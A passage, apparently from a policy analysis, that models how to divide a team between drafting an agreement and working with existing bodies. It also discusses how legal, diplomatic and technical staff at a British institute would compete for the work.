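5 + 5x + 10(1 − x) + 15x(1 − x) = 15 + 10x − 15x²

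This gives 10% if everyone is on the draft and 15% if everyone is on the working bodies. The best split puts a third of the team on the draft and gives 16.7%, which is barely better than working only on the bodies. If the draft and the bodies are substitutes, the 15 in the last term on the left becomes −3. An even split then gives less than 12%, and the best option is to have the whole team work on the bodies.

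The two approaches compete for some of the same people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the British institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. But lawyers and diplomats can work on voting rules, legal form and triggers without taking many testers away from their work. The conflict is mainly over the technical annexes, which need the same engineers as the institutes. Those annexes would also benefit most from trials, so it makes sense to write them last.
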